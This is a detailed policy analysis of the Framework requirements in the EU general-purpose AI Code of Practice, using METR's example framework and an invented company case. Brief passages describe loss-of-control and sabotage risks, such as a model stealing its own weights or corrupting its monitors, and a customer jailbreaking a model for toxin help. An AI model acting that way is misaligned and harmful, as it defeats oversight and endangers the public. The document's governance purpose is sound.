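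The merging may also explain why the final text cites Article 56(5) of the AI Act for the Framework and not Article 56(2)(d), which fits better. In the third draft, the chairs cited Article 56(2)(d) for the Framework and Article 56(5) for notifications and adequacy assessments, among other things. When they moved notifications and adequacy assessments into Commitment 1, they apparently kept Article 56(5) as the legal basis and dropped Article 56(2)(d).

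### Why there are no performance indicators

The second draft included sample "key performance indicators" for many of its measures. Those for the Framework were mostly percentages with a target of 100. One was the share of identified risks with an unacceptable tier. Another was the share of tiers for which the company had either described mitigations or stated that none existed yet, so a company could have scored 100 per cent with one sentence per tier.

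The chairs removed all the indicators from the third draft and told participants not to expect them in the final version. In their notes on model evaluation, they called several of them "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the indicator without achieving its purpose. They also rejected an indicator based on engineering hours because it did not suit the size and structure of some companies and would not have been sufficient anyway. Elsewhere, they reported that some respondents had mistakenly thought the indicators were compulsory.

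The objection about gaming applies at least as strongly to the Framework's indicators, though the notes on the Framework do not discuss them. One indicator for the Framework assessments was that they "yield a positive result", which would have rewarded a company for judging itself leniently.

LexisNexis (2025), the legal publisher, summarised the third draft as a move from prescriptive rules to a focus on results. That describes the security provisions well, since they set a goal and let companies choose the means, but it fits the Framework less well. The Framework's percentages were replaced mainly by written description and justification, and a regulator needs expert staff to tell a good justification from a poor one.

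### What participants argued about

The chairs reported the feedback without naming respondents, though they often noted when an objection came from providers. The main complaint about the Framework was the amount of paperwork. Providers in particular thought that the second draft's assessments would take a lot of effort without making models much safer, and wanted to reassess after material changes instead of on fixed dates. The chairs largely agreed, so they dropped the adherence check, made the general adequacy check yearly and promised further streamlining. The final text is a compromise that combines both checks in one assessment, due every year even if nothing has changed.

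Some respondents also argued that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are much harder to forecast than a model's capabilities, so the chairs limited the third draft's forecasts to capabilities. They suggested that companies could draw on joint forecasts made through industry groups. Allowing joint forecasts is a sensible concession, though they would reveal less about one company's own plans.

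Participants also disagreed about how much say outsiders should have. Under the first draft, companies would state when their decisions "will have input or require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. Providers worried that the related rules on external testing could lead to a "de facto pre-approval regime", and said there were too few qualified testers. Other participants insisted on mandatory outside testing before release. In the second draft, the chairs clarified that companies did not have to seek anyone's authorisation and only had to disclose whether they did. The final text keeps that approach, so apart from any external testing, a company can meet this part of the Framework by writing that nobody outside influences its decisions.

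Companies also objected to planning their responses in too much detail. The second draft would have required them to define in the Framework the corrective measures they might take after a serious incident. The chairs dropped this requirement after respondents pointed out how complex real incidents are.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what companies were already doing, but it came out the day after the final text.

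### The chairs' verdict

In a closing statement, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and a possible starting point for global standards, while acknowledging "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They were judging their own work, and few comparable texts existed. Their claim is plausible if it means that no other text at the time combined such detailed commitments with a regulator that could enforce the law behind them, but it is little evidence of whether the Frameworks would be good.

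Most of the statement concerns what the Commission still had to do. The chairs wanted the chapter reviewed about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, and for a team to follow technical developments, since nobody there had that job. Without such people, the AI Office would struggle to judge whether a Framework was state of the art.

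The chairs had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk models. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced, and urged the Commission to raise it or narrow the scope in other ways. Otherwise, smaller companies would need Frameworks designed for a few leading developers.

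### Adequacy and signatures

According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the Commission was to assess the Code's adequacy after publication. It gave a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code was published. The AI Board also found the Code adequate, but neither body assessed any company's Framework.

By 30 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had committed to signing, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online chronology of the drafting. Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the Framework commitment but must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no systemic-risk model, in which case the Framework commitment does not yet affect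 them.

Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The objection that it goes beyond the Act has some basis in the case of the Framework, which the Act does not require.

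## What the Framework must contain

Measure 1.1 of the Code lists eight items that a Framework must contain, in varying detail and in little more than a page. None of the list comes from the AI Act, so only signatories have to follow it. Samwald and colleagues wrote it to cover models that a company is still developing or uses only in-house, as well as those on the market.

| Item | Level of detail |
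|---|---|
| Processes and measures for assessing and mitigating risk, both implemented and planned | High-level description |
| Trigger points for lighter-touch evaluations | Description and justification |
| Criteria for acceptable risk, including systemic risk tiers | Description and justification |
| Mitigations for each tier | High-level description |
| When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Estimates, with justifications, assumptions and uncertainties |
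| Influence of outside actors on decisions to proceed | Description |
| Allocation of responsibility for systemic risk | Description |
| How the company updates the Framework | Description |

The Code does not define these levels, but other parts of the chapter give a rough idea of them. In the Model Report, a signatory must give a "detailed justification" of why a model's risks are acceptable, and in its own records it must keep a "detailed description" of its evaluations. A high-level description presumably needs less detail, enough for a reader to understand what the company does but not to repeat it. A company that only lists its tiers or testing dates has not justified them, because a justification has to give reasons.

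Companies must give reasons mainly for the thresholds they set themselves, such as how much risk is acceptable and when to test. They need only describe their safeguards and internal organisation. Under one recital, the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, so a company whose models are close to dangerous capabilities should write more than one whose models are far from them. Small companies may shorten their Model Reports, but Commitment 1 has no matching allowance for Frameworks. To justify a shorter Framework, they can only cite a general recital that favours simpler ways to comply.

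The document as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at the time, so a company can't meet the standard just by copying its competitors. What would meet it is less clear, because there is no agreed way to rank, for example, two justifications for a testing schedule.

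### Processes and measures

The broadest item is a high-level description of the company's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk "to adhere to this Chapter". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary AI developer, is the most thorough outside attempt to work out what this involves. METR put it in the public domain so that companies could reuse it, and included a key showing which passages derive from which provisions. It published one version in August 2025 and a longer one in November that also covers SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

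METR interprets the item as covering Commitments 2 to 6, from identifying risks to securing the model. It reasons that the glossary defines risk assessment as Commitments 2 to 4, and that the mitigations are in Commitments 5 and 6. But the glossary's definition of "systemic risk mitigations" also includes "governance mitigations", which it places in Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. Read literally, the item therefore also covers Model Reports, responsibility within the company, incident reporting and record-keeping. The difference hardly affects METR's example, which has sections on these subjects, but a company that relied on METR's reading could leave incident reporting out of its Framework.

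A weak Framework would simply restate the Code's requirements as promises. A company could write that it "identifies systemic risks through a structured process" and "implements appropriate safety mitigations", and a reader would learn nothing beyond what is already in the Code. METR's example comes close to this in places. Its list of model capabilities to consider when identifying risks condenses an appendix of the Code almost point by point.

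A full Framework would name the company's methods and show which are already in place. For security, the Code requires each signatory to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A useful Framework would state the company's goal, outline the main protections in place, and list planned ones with a date for each, so that readers don't mistake a planned protection for an existing one.

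### The four specified risks

A signatory has some freedom in deciding which risks its models pose, but it must always include four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier to build or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
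- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The full definitions are broader than the labels suggest. The CBRN risk includes accidents, so a Framework that dealt only with terrorists would be incomplete. Loss of control can arise from a model that improves itself or builds other AI systems on its own, which is why METR put its tier for automated AI research under loss of control. The definition of harmful manipulation particularly emphasizes long conversations in which people are unaware of the influence or can't reasonably detect it.

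Signatories must look for further systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, the concentration of power and threats to privacy. A company looks for these risks in each model, but it must put its criteria for accepting them in its company-wide Framework. So if a new model poses a systemic risk that earlier ones did not, the company must add criteria for that risk to its Framework.

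### Trigger points

Between full risk assessments, signatories run lighter-touch evaluations to catch a jump in a model's abilities early. These can be as simple as a set of automated tests. The Framework must describe and justify the trigger points for these evaluations and how the signatory uses those points. The Code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation it uses when running, or its "affordances", such as the tools available to it.

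A company that promised evaluations "at appropriate points during development" would not have described any trigger points. METR's November version calls for an evaluation at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training (the fine-tuning that follows a model's main training run), and before the company gives the model to new teams, gives it new tools, or relies on it for significant internal operations. The list includes no fixed interval in months, though METR separately provides for a full assessment of the most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

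METR left the justification blank, with a note telling the company to add one. This was probably unavoidable, because whether a doubling of compute is a sensible interval depends on how much a company's models improve with each doubling, and only the company has those figures. However, a company could neglect this part of the item most easily, since a list of trigger points looks complete without it. A full justification would use results from earlier models to show that a new model is unlikely to go from harmless to dangerous between two checks.

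### Acceptance criteria and tiers

The acceptance criteria are the core of the Framework, because under Commitment 4 a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include systemic risk tiers. For other risks it identifies, a signatory may use different criteria only if tiers are unsuitable.

A signatory must define its tiers in terms of what a model can do. It may add the model's propensities (what it tends to do), estimates of risk or other suitable measures, but these can't stand alone, so a tier defined only as "expected damage above €1 billion a year" would not be enough. This rule suits weapons and hacking better than loss of control, where the danger depends as much on a model's inclination to resist its developers as on its ability to do so. METR dealt with this by writing a separate tier for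 sabotage, which covers models able to undermine a company's most important safety work, for instance by stealing their own weights or corrupting the systems that monitor them.

Tiers must also be measurable. METR's first cyber tier, for instance, describes a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself, at no greater cost than hiring human experts. That description alone can't be measured, but METR turns it into a test that can. A model reaches the tier if it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

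Other risks are harder to measure. METR acknowledges that its descriptions do not always explain how to measure a tier, and its sabotage tier includes no figure. For harmful manipulation, METR's August version left the tier blank and told developers to define one, although it suggested mitigations such as a ban on manipulative uses. At that time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no persuasion threshold for METR to borrow. The Code makes no exception for risks that are hard to measure, so a signatory must still define a tier for them.

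METR's CBRN tier covers models whose expert-level guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed in making or using a chemical or biological weapon able to kill more than 100 people. METR tests for this by comparing a model's scores on biology benchmarks with those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had all decided, as a precaution, to treat them as possibly having reached a similar level. This is practical, but it ties the tier to other companies' caution rather than to direct evidence of danger. METR also leaves out radiological weapons, because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons, because AI can't supply the materials, although both are part of the specified risk. The Code does not require a tier for every kind of weapon, so a signatory could probably do the same if it gave its reasons.

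At least one tier for each risk must be a level the model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to write a higher one. METR pointed out in August 2025 that companies whose models had already reached its CBRN tier would need a second. It suggested one for models that could give experts the capabilities of a state weapons programme. In November it added a second cyber tier to its example, based on challenges that take an expert 40 hours.

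The Code does not limit the distance between tiers. A company could technically comply by defining one tier that its models passed long ago and another so extreme that it may never matter, leaving it no additional safeguards to describe for anything in between. The only obstacle is the duty to justify the tiers, so that justification matters more than the number of tiers.

A signatory must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether risks are acceptable, and why its method "ensures" that they are. This applies to each risk and to the overall risk, which is easy to overlook in a document organised by type of danger. Suppose a model falls just short of the top tier for both cyber offence and loss of control. It may be more dangerous than either result suggests, because a model that can break into computer systems also has more ways to escape supervision. A full Framework would explain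 who weighs the results together and what combination would stop a release, not just state that the company considers overall risk.

Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has released something dangerous belong here too, since they change which risks the company will accept. The Code does not mention them. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories on 17 July 2026 that they should use these "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This position is more lenient than a literal reading of the Code, under which a company must show that the risks from its own models are acceptable, whatever its competitors do. It also does not define "exceptional", so a signatory that wants such a clause should at least define the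 circumstances in its Framework.

### Mitigations for each tier

The company must describe, at a high level, the safety and security mitigations it would need at each tier, including tiers that no model has reached. "Enhanced safeguards" would be too vague, because it does not distinguish one tier from the next. The company does not have to explain how each safeguard works. For a distant tier, it could describe an objective, such as keeping out state-backed thieves, without yet knowing how to achieve it.

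METR organises the mitigations by stage. For its 40-hour cyber tier, a developer needs level 4 on RAND's security scale before it begins development, and has to warn government cybersecurity agencies about the capabilities it expects. Before using the model internally, it has to confine the work to isolated test environments and log everything. Before release, it has to restrict the riskiest abilities to users who have passed background checks, and cap those users' usage. METR cautions that its mitigations may not be sufficient for their tiers and that the Code does not prescribe them.

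Some protections, especially those against theft, have to be in place before training starts, when nobody knows which tier the finished model will reach. A company therefore has to act on a forecast of the tier and correct it with evaluations along the way. This makes the Framework's timeline estimates and trigger points more useful than they may appear from the Code's short list.

This item requires a company only to describe its safeguards, but in practice the company must also argue, to some extent, that they are adequate. If a model has reached a dangerous tier, its risk is acceptable only because of the safeguards, so a justification of the acceptance criteria that left them out would be incomplete.

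### Timeline estimates

For each risk that has tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company must give reasons for the estimate, including the assumptions behind it and the main uncertainties.

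The company must estimate when it will have such a model, not when it will release one, so a model kept in-house counts. It needs to forecast only the next tier. If it has defined three tiers and reached the lowest, it must estimate when it will reach the middle one but not the top one. The Code is less clear about a company whose models have not reached any tier, but presumably that company should forecast when it will reach its lowest.

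Forecasts of when a company's models will reach a risk tier are better given as probabilities attached to dates, since anyone who has the document can later compare them with events. "Within the next few years" would be a poor answer even with a paragraph of caveats, because almost nothing that happened could prove it wrong. One wrong forecast proves little, but a company whose models repeatedly reach tiers at dates it had thought unlikely should start planning its safeguards earlier.

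### An invented entry for cyber offence

The following entry, including the company and all its figures, is invented. It shows how the items on trigger points, tiers, mitigations and timelines could fit together for one risk. The lower two tiers use METR's measure of eight-hour and 40-hour challenges. As of 1 December 2026, the company's best model solves half of the challenges that take an expert ten hours, so it has reached Tier 1.

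| Tier | What the model can do | Mitigations, in addition to those of lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reached) | Solve half of a set of hacking challenges that take an expert 8 hours | Protection of the weights against well-organised criminals; training to refuse requests for attacks; filters on the model's answers; monitoring of accounts for misuse |
| 2 (not reached) | Solve half of a set of challenges that take an expert 40 hours | Protection of the weights against state-backed thieves; internal use only on isolated, logged systems; advanced hacking abilities only for customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked |
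| 3 (not reached) | Break into a realistic company network, with people actively defending it, in at least 10 of 20 attempts | No release; internal use only by named staff; notice to government cybersecurity agencies |

**Acceptance.** The company accepts the cyber risk from a model only if the mitigations for every tier the model has reached are in place and outside testers have failed to get around them. It chose eight hours because a model at that level replaces a paid specialist's day of work, and 40 hours because a week of such work is enough for a multi-stage attack. As a safety margin, it applies the Tier 2 mitigations as soon as a model can solve half of the 20-hour challenges, since determined attackers may get more out of a model than the company's own testers do.

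**Trigger points.** The company runs an automated set of challenges each time a model's effective compute doubles from the level of the last fully assessed model, and at least every three months. It does a full assessment if the model solves half of the 15-hour challenges.

The company justifies the compute interval with results from its last four models. Each doubling of effective compute multiplied the length of the challenges they could solve by at most 1.6. At that rate, the current ten hours would become 16 after one doubling, about 26 after two and about 41 after three. The company would therefore expect at least two checks before a model reached Tier 2, and the safety margin would already apply by the second. It chose the three-month interval because, even in its fastest forecast, the length of solvable challenges doubles only every four months.

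**Timeline.** Going from ten hours to 40 takes two doublings, so the time to Tier 2 is twice the doubling time. The company is unsure how long a doubling will take, and gives these probabilities:

| If the length doubles every | The company has a Tier 2 model on | Probability of having one by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 August 2027 | 15% |
| 6 months | 1 December 2027 | 50% |
| 9 months | 1 June 2028 | 75% |
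| 12 months | 1 December 2028 | 90% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers later dates and the possibility that the company never builds such a model. The forecast assumes that progress stays fairly steady, that the company gets the chips it has ordered, and that the estimates of how long experts take are roughly right. The model could arrive sooner than forecast if a new training method proves unusually effective, or later if some of the challenges have leaked into the training data, which would make the current model look more capable than it is.

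This entry would probably count as a full answer, but it has weaknesses. Four earlier models are a small sample for deriving a maximum growth rate. Hacking challenges also differ from real attacks, in which the target may respond and a failed attempt may alert it. The entry covers only one risk, so the company would still need tiers for the other three specified risks and an explanation of how it judges all of them together.

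### Outside influence on decisions

The Framework must state whether input from external actors, including governments, influences the company's decisions to develop, release or use its models and, if so, describe the process. If there is no such influence, the company can say so in one sentence. This requirement does not cover the results of independent external evaluations.

For other companies, the difficulty is interpreting "external". The glossary defines "independent external" people and organisations as those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. This item omits "independent", so it probably also covers outsiders with a stake in the outcome, such as a major investor or a cloud supplier that could press for an earlier release. If so, an answer that mentioned only government testers would be incomplete.

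"We consult relevant stakeholders where appropriate" would also be too vague. A full answer would name the kinds of bodies involved, when the company consults them, what they get to see, and whether they can block a decision or only advise. For example, a company could explain in three sentences of its Framework that a government institute receives a model two weeks before release and can ask for a delay, but that the chief executive makes the final decision. The company must later state in the Model Report whether outside input informed its decision on a particular model, so a reader of both documents can tell whether it followed the process it described.

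### Who is responsible

The item on responsibility refers to Commitment 8, under which a signatory assigns four roles across the levels of its organisation, from the board to operational teams. Measure 8.1 includes an example structure for these roles. A signatory that adopts it, as appropriate for the risks from its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. This presumption is separate from the AI Act's "presumption of conformity".

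| Role | Task | Who has it in the model structure |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research and product development, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking that work, including through risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
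| Assurance | Telling the board or a similar body whether the processes are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

Under the model structure, the people whose work creates a risk own that risk, and someone who does not share their targets checks on them. Smaller companies can simplify this, for instance by giving oversight to a single board member. Other companies may also use a different structure, but they then lose the benefit of the presumption and have to show that their structure is clear enough.

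The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) sets out how to interpret Commitment 8. It confirms that providers must describe the allocation of risk responsibility in their Frameworks, and focuses on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect). It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

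The two principles may conflict. Proportionality favours letting a small company combine roles, but *effet utile* counts against formally assigning the four roles while having the person who checks the risks report to the person who wants to release the model. The report is presented as answering a research question, so it is probably not binding guidance. A signatory whose Framework departs from the checklist would still do well to be ready to explain why.

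A full description would assign each of the four roles to a named post or committee, set out which decisions each can make, and show the reporting line of the person in charge of monitoring. A statement that "senior leadership is responsible for safety, with oversight from the board" would be a thin one. Commitment 8 also covers staff, money and computing resources for these roles, and a healthy "risk culture" in which employees can challenge decisions. The item on responsibility does not clearly cover resources or culture, but the glossary defines mitigations widely enough that both belong in the general description of processes. METR's example has a section on each.

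### How the Framework changes

Finally, the company must describe how it will update the Framework, including how it will determine that a new version is "confirmed". The glossary defines a confirmed document as one that has received the approvals required by "the applicable governance procedures". In practice these are mostly the company's own procedures, so the company largely decides who has to approve a change.

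How a company confirms a new version matters because the deadline for giving the AI Office access to that version runs from its confirmation. If a Framework states only that "leadership approves updates as appropriate", staff could work to a new version for weeks while the company maintained that nobody had formally confirmed it. A precise rule, such as one requiring a recorded vote of a board committee, would prevent disputes about the confirmation date.

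A full description of how the Framework is updated would also cover who can propose a change, whom the company consults, which events lead to a review, and whether small corrections go through a shorter process. If they do, the company should define "small", since changing one number in a tier can matter more than rewriting a chapter. METR's November version has separate parts for what prompts a review, what the review covers, and the log of changes.

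## Carrying out, assessing and updating the Framework

Signatories must carry out what their Frameworks describe. Measure 1.2 of the Code divides this work into two linked processes for each model. The continuous process consists mostly of small checks throughout the model's life. The full process is a thorough assessment that the Signatory completes before release and repeats when circumstances change.

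The AI Act does not prescribe these two processes, but in guidelines that METR quotes in its example Framework, the Commission similarly interprets Article 55(1) as requiring providers to assess and mitigate risk continuously for each model. Providers may do so by combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. A provider that has not signed the Code can organise the work differently, but under this interpretation, testing a model only once would not be enough.

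| | Continuous process | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| When | Throughout the model's life | At least before the model goes on the market, and when its Model Report needs updating |
| Content | Lighter-touch evaluations, monitoring after release, attention to serious incidents, mitigation as needed | Identify risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable; if not, mitigate and repeat |
| Standard for evaluations | No detailed standard for the lighter-touch ones | Rigorous and state of the art, with qualified staff and enough time |
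| Outside testers | Free access to the model after release | Required, with two exceptions |

### The continuous process

The company runs lighter-touch evaluations at the trigger points in its Framework. These do not have to meet the Code's detailed rules for model evaluations, and the Code sets no minimum for them. A company could pick tests that all its recent models pass and learn very little from them.

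After release, the company also monitors how the model behaves and how people use it. Samwald and colleagues list eleven example methods, including user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The company must consider the list but can choose which methods to use. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning where it exists. This access isn't required if the company can show that the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

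If these checks, or information about serious incidents, point to a problem, the company assesses the model more broadly or deeply, or starts the full process. It also adds mitigations based on what it finds. The Code does not specify how strong a warning has to be to trigger this response. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, identifies this as a weak point for oversight because outsiders can see little of how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk. GovAI also found that evaluations have mostly covered standard public releases and have less consistently covered arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which can change a model's risks considerably.

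### The full process

In the full process, the company first identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios of how each could cause harm. It then analyses each risk by gathering background information, evaluating the model, tracing how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.

In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos considered this modelling and estimation a major advance, because companies had mostly just compared test results with capability thresholds. The advance may be smaller in practice, since an estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", which a company could easily derive from the same test results.

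The rules for the evaluations are stricter. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. For most risks, the Code treats 20 business days as enough time. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an already assessed one or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. If the company found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

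The company decides whether the risks are acceptable by applying the criteria in its Framework with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the tests, that the tests understated its abilities, or that users get around the safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the company adds mitigations and repeats the process from risk identification, though it can reuse earlier results that still hold. In the meantime, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

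Once the model is on the market, the company must repeat the full process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Model Report's case for accepting the risks. It must also repeat the process when it updates the reports on its most capable models, which it must do at least every six months. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model is due for release in less than a month, or if the model is about as safe as an assessed one for every identified risk.

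All these fixed occasions depend on the model reaching the market. For a model that never does, only a warning from the continuous process would clearly require the full process. Papadatos goes too far, however, in concluding that the Code leaves out models that a company trains and uses only for its own research, because the continuous process covers development and the Framework has to take account of models in use.

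Measure 4.2 makes this harder to interpret. It lets a company continue developing or using a model only if the company has found the risks acceptable, and that finding is a step in the full process. Presumably a company can make a provisional finding from its lighter checks during development, though the Code does not describe one.

### One model from training to upgrade

For example, the invented company from the cyber offence entry set its limits at 15-hour hacking challenges for a full assessment and 20-hour challenges for the Tier 2 mitigations.

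On 11 January 2027 the company starts the main training run for a new model. Under the guidelines that METR quotes, the model's lifecycle begins on that date. In March, after one doubling of effective compute, the model solves half of the 14-hour challenges, so training continues. In late May, after another doubling, it solves half of the 21-hour challenges and passes both limits. The company pauses training for two weeks to finish strengthening its protection of the weights. It had begun this work in January because it had forecast some chance of needing the stronger protection that year. It also moves all internal use to isolated, logged systems.

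The full process takes from June to August. Outside testers get past the filters that should block help with cyberattacks. The Framework accepts cyber risk only if such testers fail, so the company can't release the model. The company rebuilds the filters, starts checking the identity of customers who want advanced hacking abilities, and goes through the four steps again. It keeps its earlier results on biological weapons because nothing relevant to them has changed. This time the testers fail, and the model goes on the market on 1 September with a Model Report.

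In November, the company's monitoring shows that some customers get much better results by letting the model work on a single task for days, which the company had not tested. The company repeats the full process where the new information matters and updates the Model Report. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for this. If the results suggest that the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

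In January 2028 the company prepares an upgrade, with more fine-tuning and a tool for controlling other software. The upgrade comes from the same main training run, so the Commission's guidelines treat it as the same model. But because the company is changing the model deliberately this time, it must complete the full process and the updated report before selling the upgrade.

### When a Framework assessment is due

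Because a company can follow a bad Framework, Measure 1.3 requires signatories to assess both the Framework itself and whether they have followed it. This Framework assessment is due every 12 months, counted from when the signatory places "the model" on the market, or sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined".

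Most signatories have several models, and the text does not specify which one starts the twelve-month count. Separate cycles for each model would produce nearly identical assessments every few months, so counting from the earliest relevant release seems most sensible. A company that released a new model in August 2025 would then have had to complete its first assessment by August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. It is also unclear whether an early assessment restarts the count. If a company releases its only model in September and does an early assessment in March, the next could be due six months later, in September, or twelve months later, in March, though September fits the wording better.

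The Code gives three examples of grounds for an early assessment:

- **Development:** the company will materially change how it develops models, and can reasonably foresee that this will make the risks from at least one of them unacceptable.
- **Incidents:** serious incidents or near misses have occurred that probably indicate unacceptable risks from at least one of the company's models.
- **Changed risks:** the risks from at least one model have changed materially or are likely to, for example because safeguards have become less effective or the model has developed new capabilities or propensities.

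The example about incidents also covers "similar models", including competitors' models. If another company's similarly capable model helped someone shut down a hospital network, a signatory would have to consider whether its own model could do the same.

The example about changed risks is the broadest, because it applies even if the change makes no risk unacceptable. Read alone, it could require an assessment for almost every major release, since each brings materially new capabilities. But all three examples are meant to illustrate what undermines the Framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. If a Framework already has a tier and suitable mitigations for a new capability, a model that reaches that tier as forecast does not show that the Framework is inadequate. A company that relies on this argument should be confident in its forecast, because one of the Code's recitals calls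 for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of controlling systemic risk.

### Adequacy and adherence

In the adequacy half of the assessment, the company examines whether the Framework's processes and measures are appropriate for the risks from its models. It has to consider how it develops, sells and uses the models now, and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. A Framework that suits today's models can be badly out of date a year later. For example, a company that plans to let its models run experiments unsupervised by next summer needs to check now whether its trigger points and safeguards would be adequate for that use.

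In the adherence half of the assessment, the company must record "any instances" since the last assessment in which it did not follow the Framework, and the reasons. It must also set out what it needs to do to keep following the Framework. If the past breaches or the outstanding work create a risk of future breaches, the company must include remediation plans in the assessment.

Only a material problem triggers an early assessment, but every assessment must cover all breaches, even a test that ran a week late. This makes a precise Framework riskier for a company than a vague one, because a promise to test every three months is easier to breach than a promise to test "regularly". The duty to describe and justify trigger points partly counteracts this incentive to be vague.

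### Updates and the changelog

Signatories update the Framework "as appropriate", including without undue delay after an assessment, to keep its contents current and at least state of the art. Each update, even a small correction, needs a version number, the date of the change, and a changelog describing how and why the text changed.

The reasons are the most useful part of the changelog. A reader would learn almost nothing from an entry such as "Revised the monitoring section to reflect current practice". If the entry instead read "Extended the deadline for reviewing alerts from 24 to 72 hours because the number of alerts had tripled", the reader could judge whether the company had solved a problem or merely lowered its standards.

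The Code does not define "without undue delay" for Framework updates. The AI Act uses the same phrase for serious incidents, and for those the Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the initial report, depending on the harm. It sets no such deadline for updating the Framework or for finishing an early assessment. A company could therefore take weeks to decide that it had grounds for an assessment, months to complete it, and more time to approve a new text. The five business days for giving the AI Office access would begin only after that approval.

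A fixed number of days might not suit every case, since replacing one outdated figure takes less work than designing a new tier. But the company should at least be able to explain each stage of the delay. In their closing statement on the European Commission's chapter, the chairs asked the AI Office to give continuing guidance on how to comply, which could usefully cover these time limits.

### A near miss worked through

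Suppose the invented company's Framework commits its staff to reviewing every alert about weapons-related misuse within 24 hours. In March 2028 a customer uses a jailbreak to get the model's help making a toxin. An automated monitor raises an alert the same day, but nobody reviews it for nine days. A supplier refuses to sell the customer an ingredient and calls the police, who contact the company, and nobody is harmed.

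The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. A fatal poisoning would have been a serious incident, so this case fits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, but acknowledges that the field had no agreed definition as of July 2025. The Code does not require a separate report of a near miss to the AI Office, which receives data on near misses mainly as background in reports on actual serious incidents.

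Even the threshold for a serious incident is uncertain. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which covered one of the real cases of 2026, said the Act is not entirely clear on this. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) warned that future cases may fall outside the duty to report.

To decide whether the near miss triggers a Framework assessment, the company has to consider what the case shows about its safeguards and conduct. If its testers find that slight variations of the jailbreak still work, a safeguard it relied on is materially less effective than it had assumed, which is one of the Code's examples of grounds for an assessment. The grounds are much weaker if the jailbreak depended on a flaw the company has since fixed and the model gave the customer nothing beyond what is in a standard textbook.

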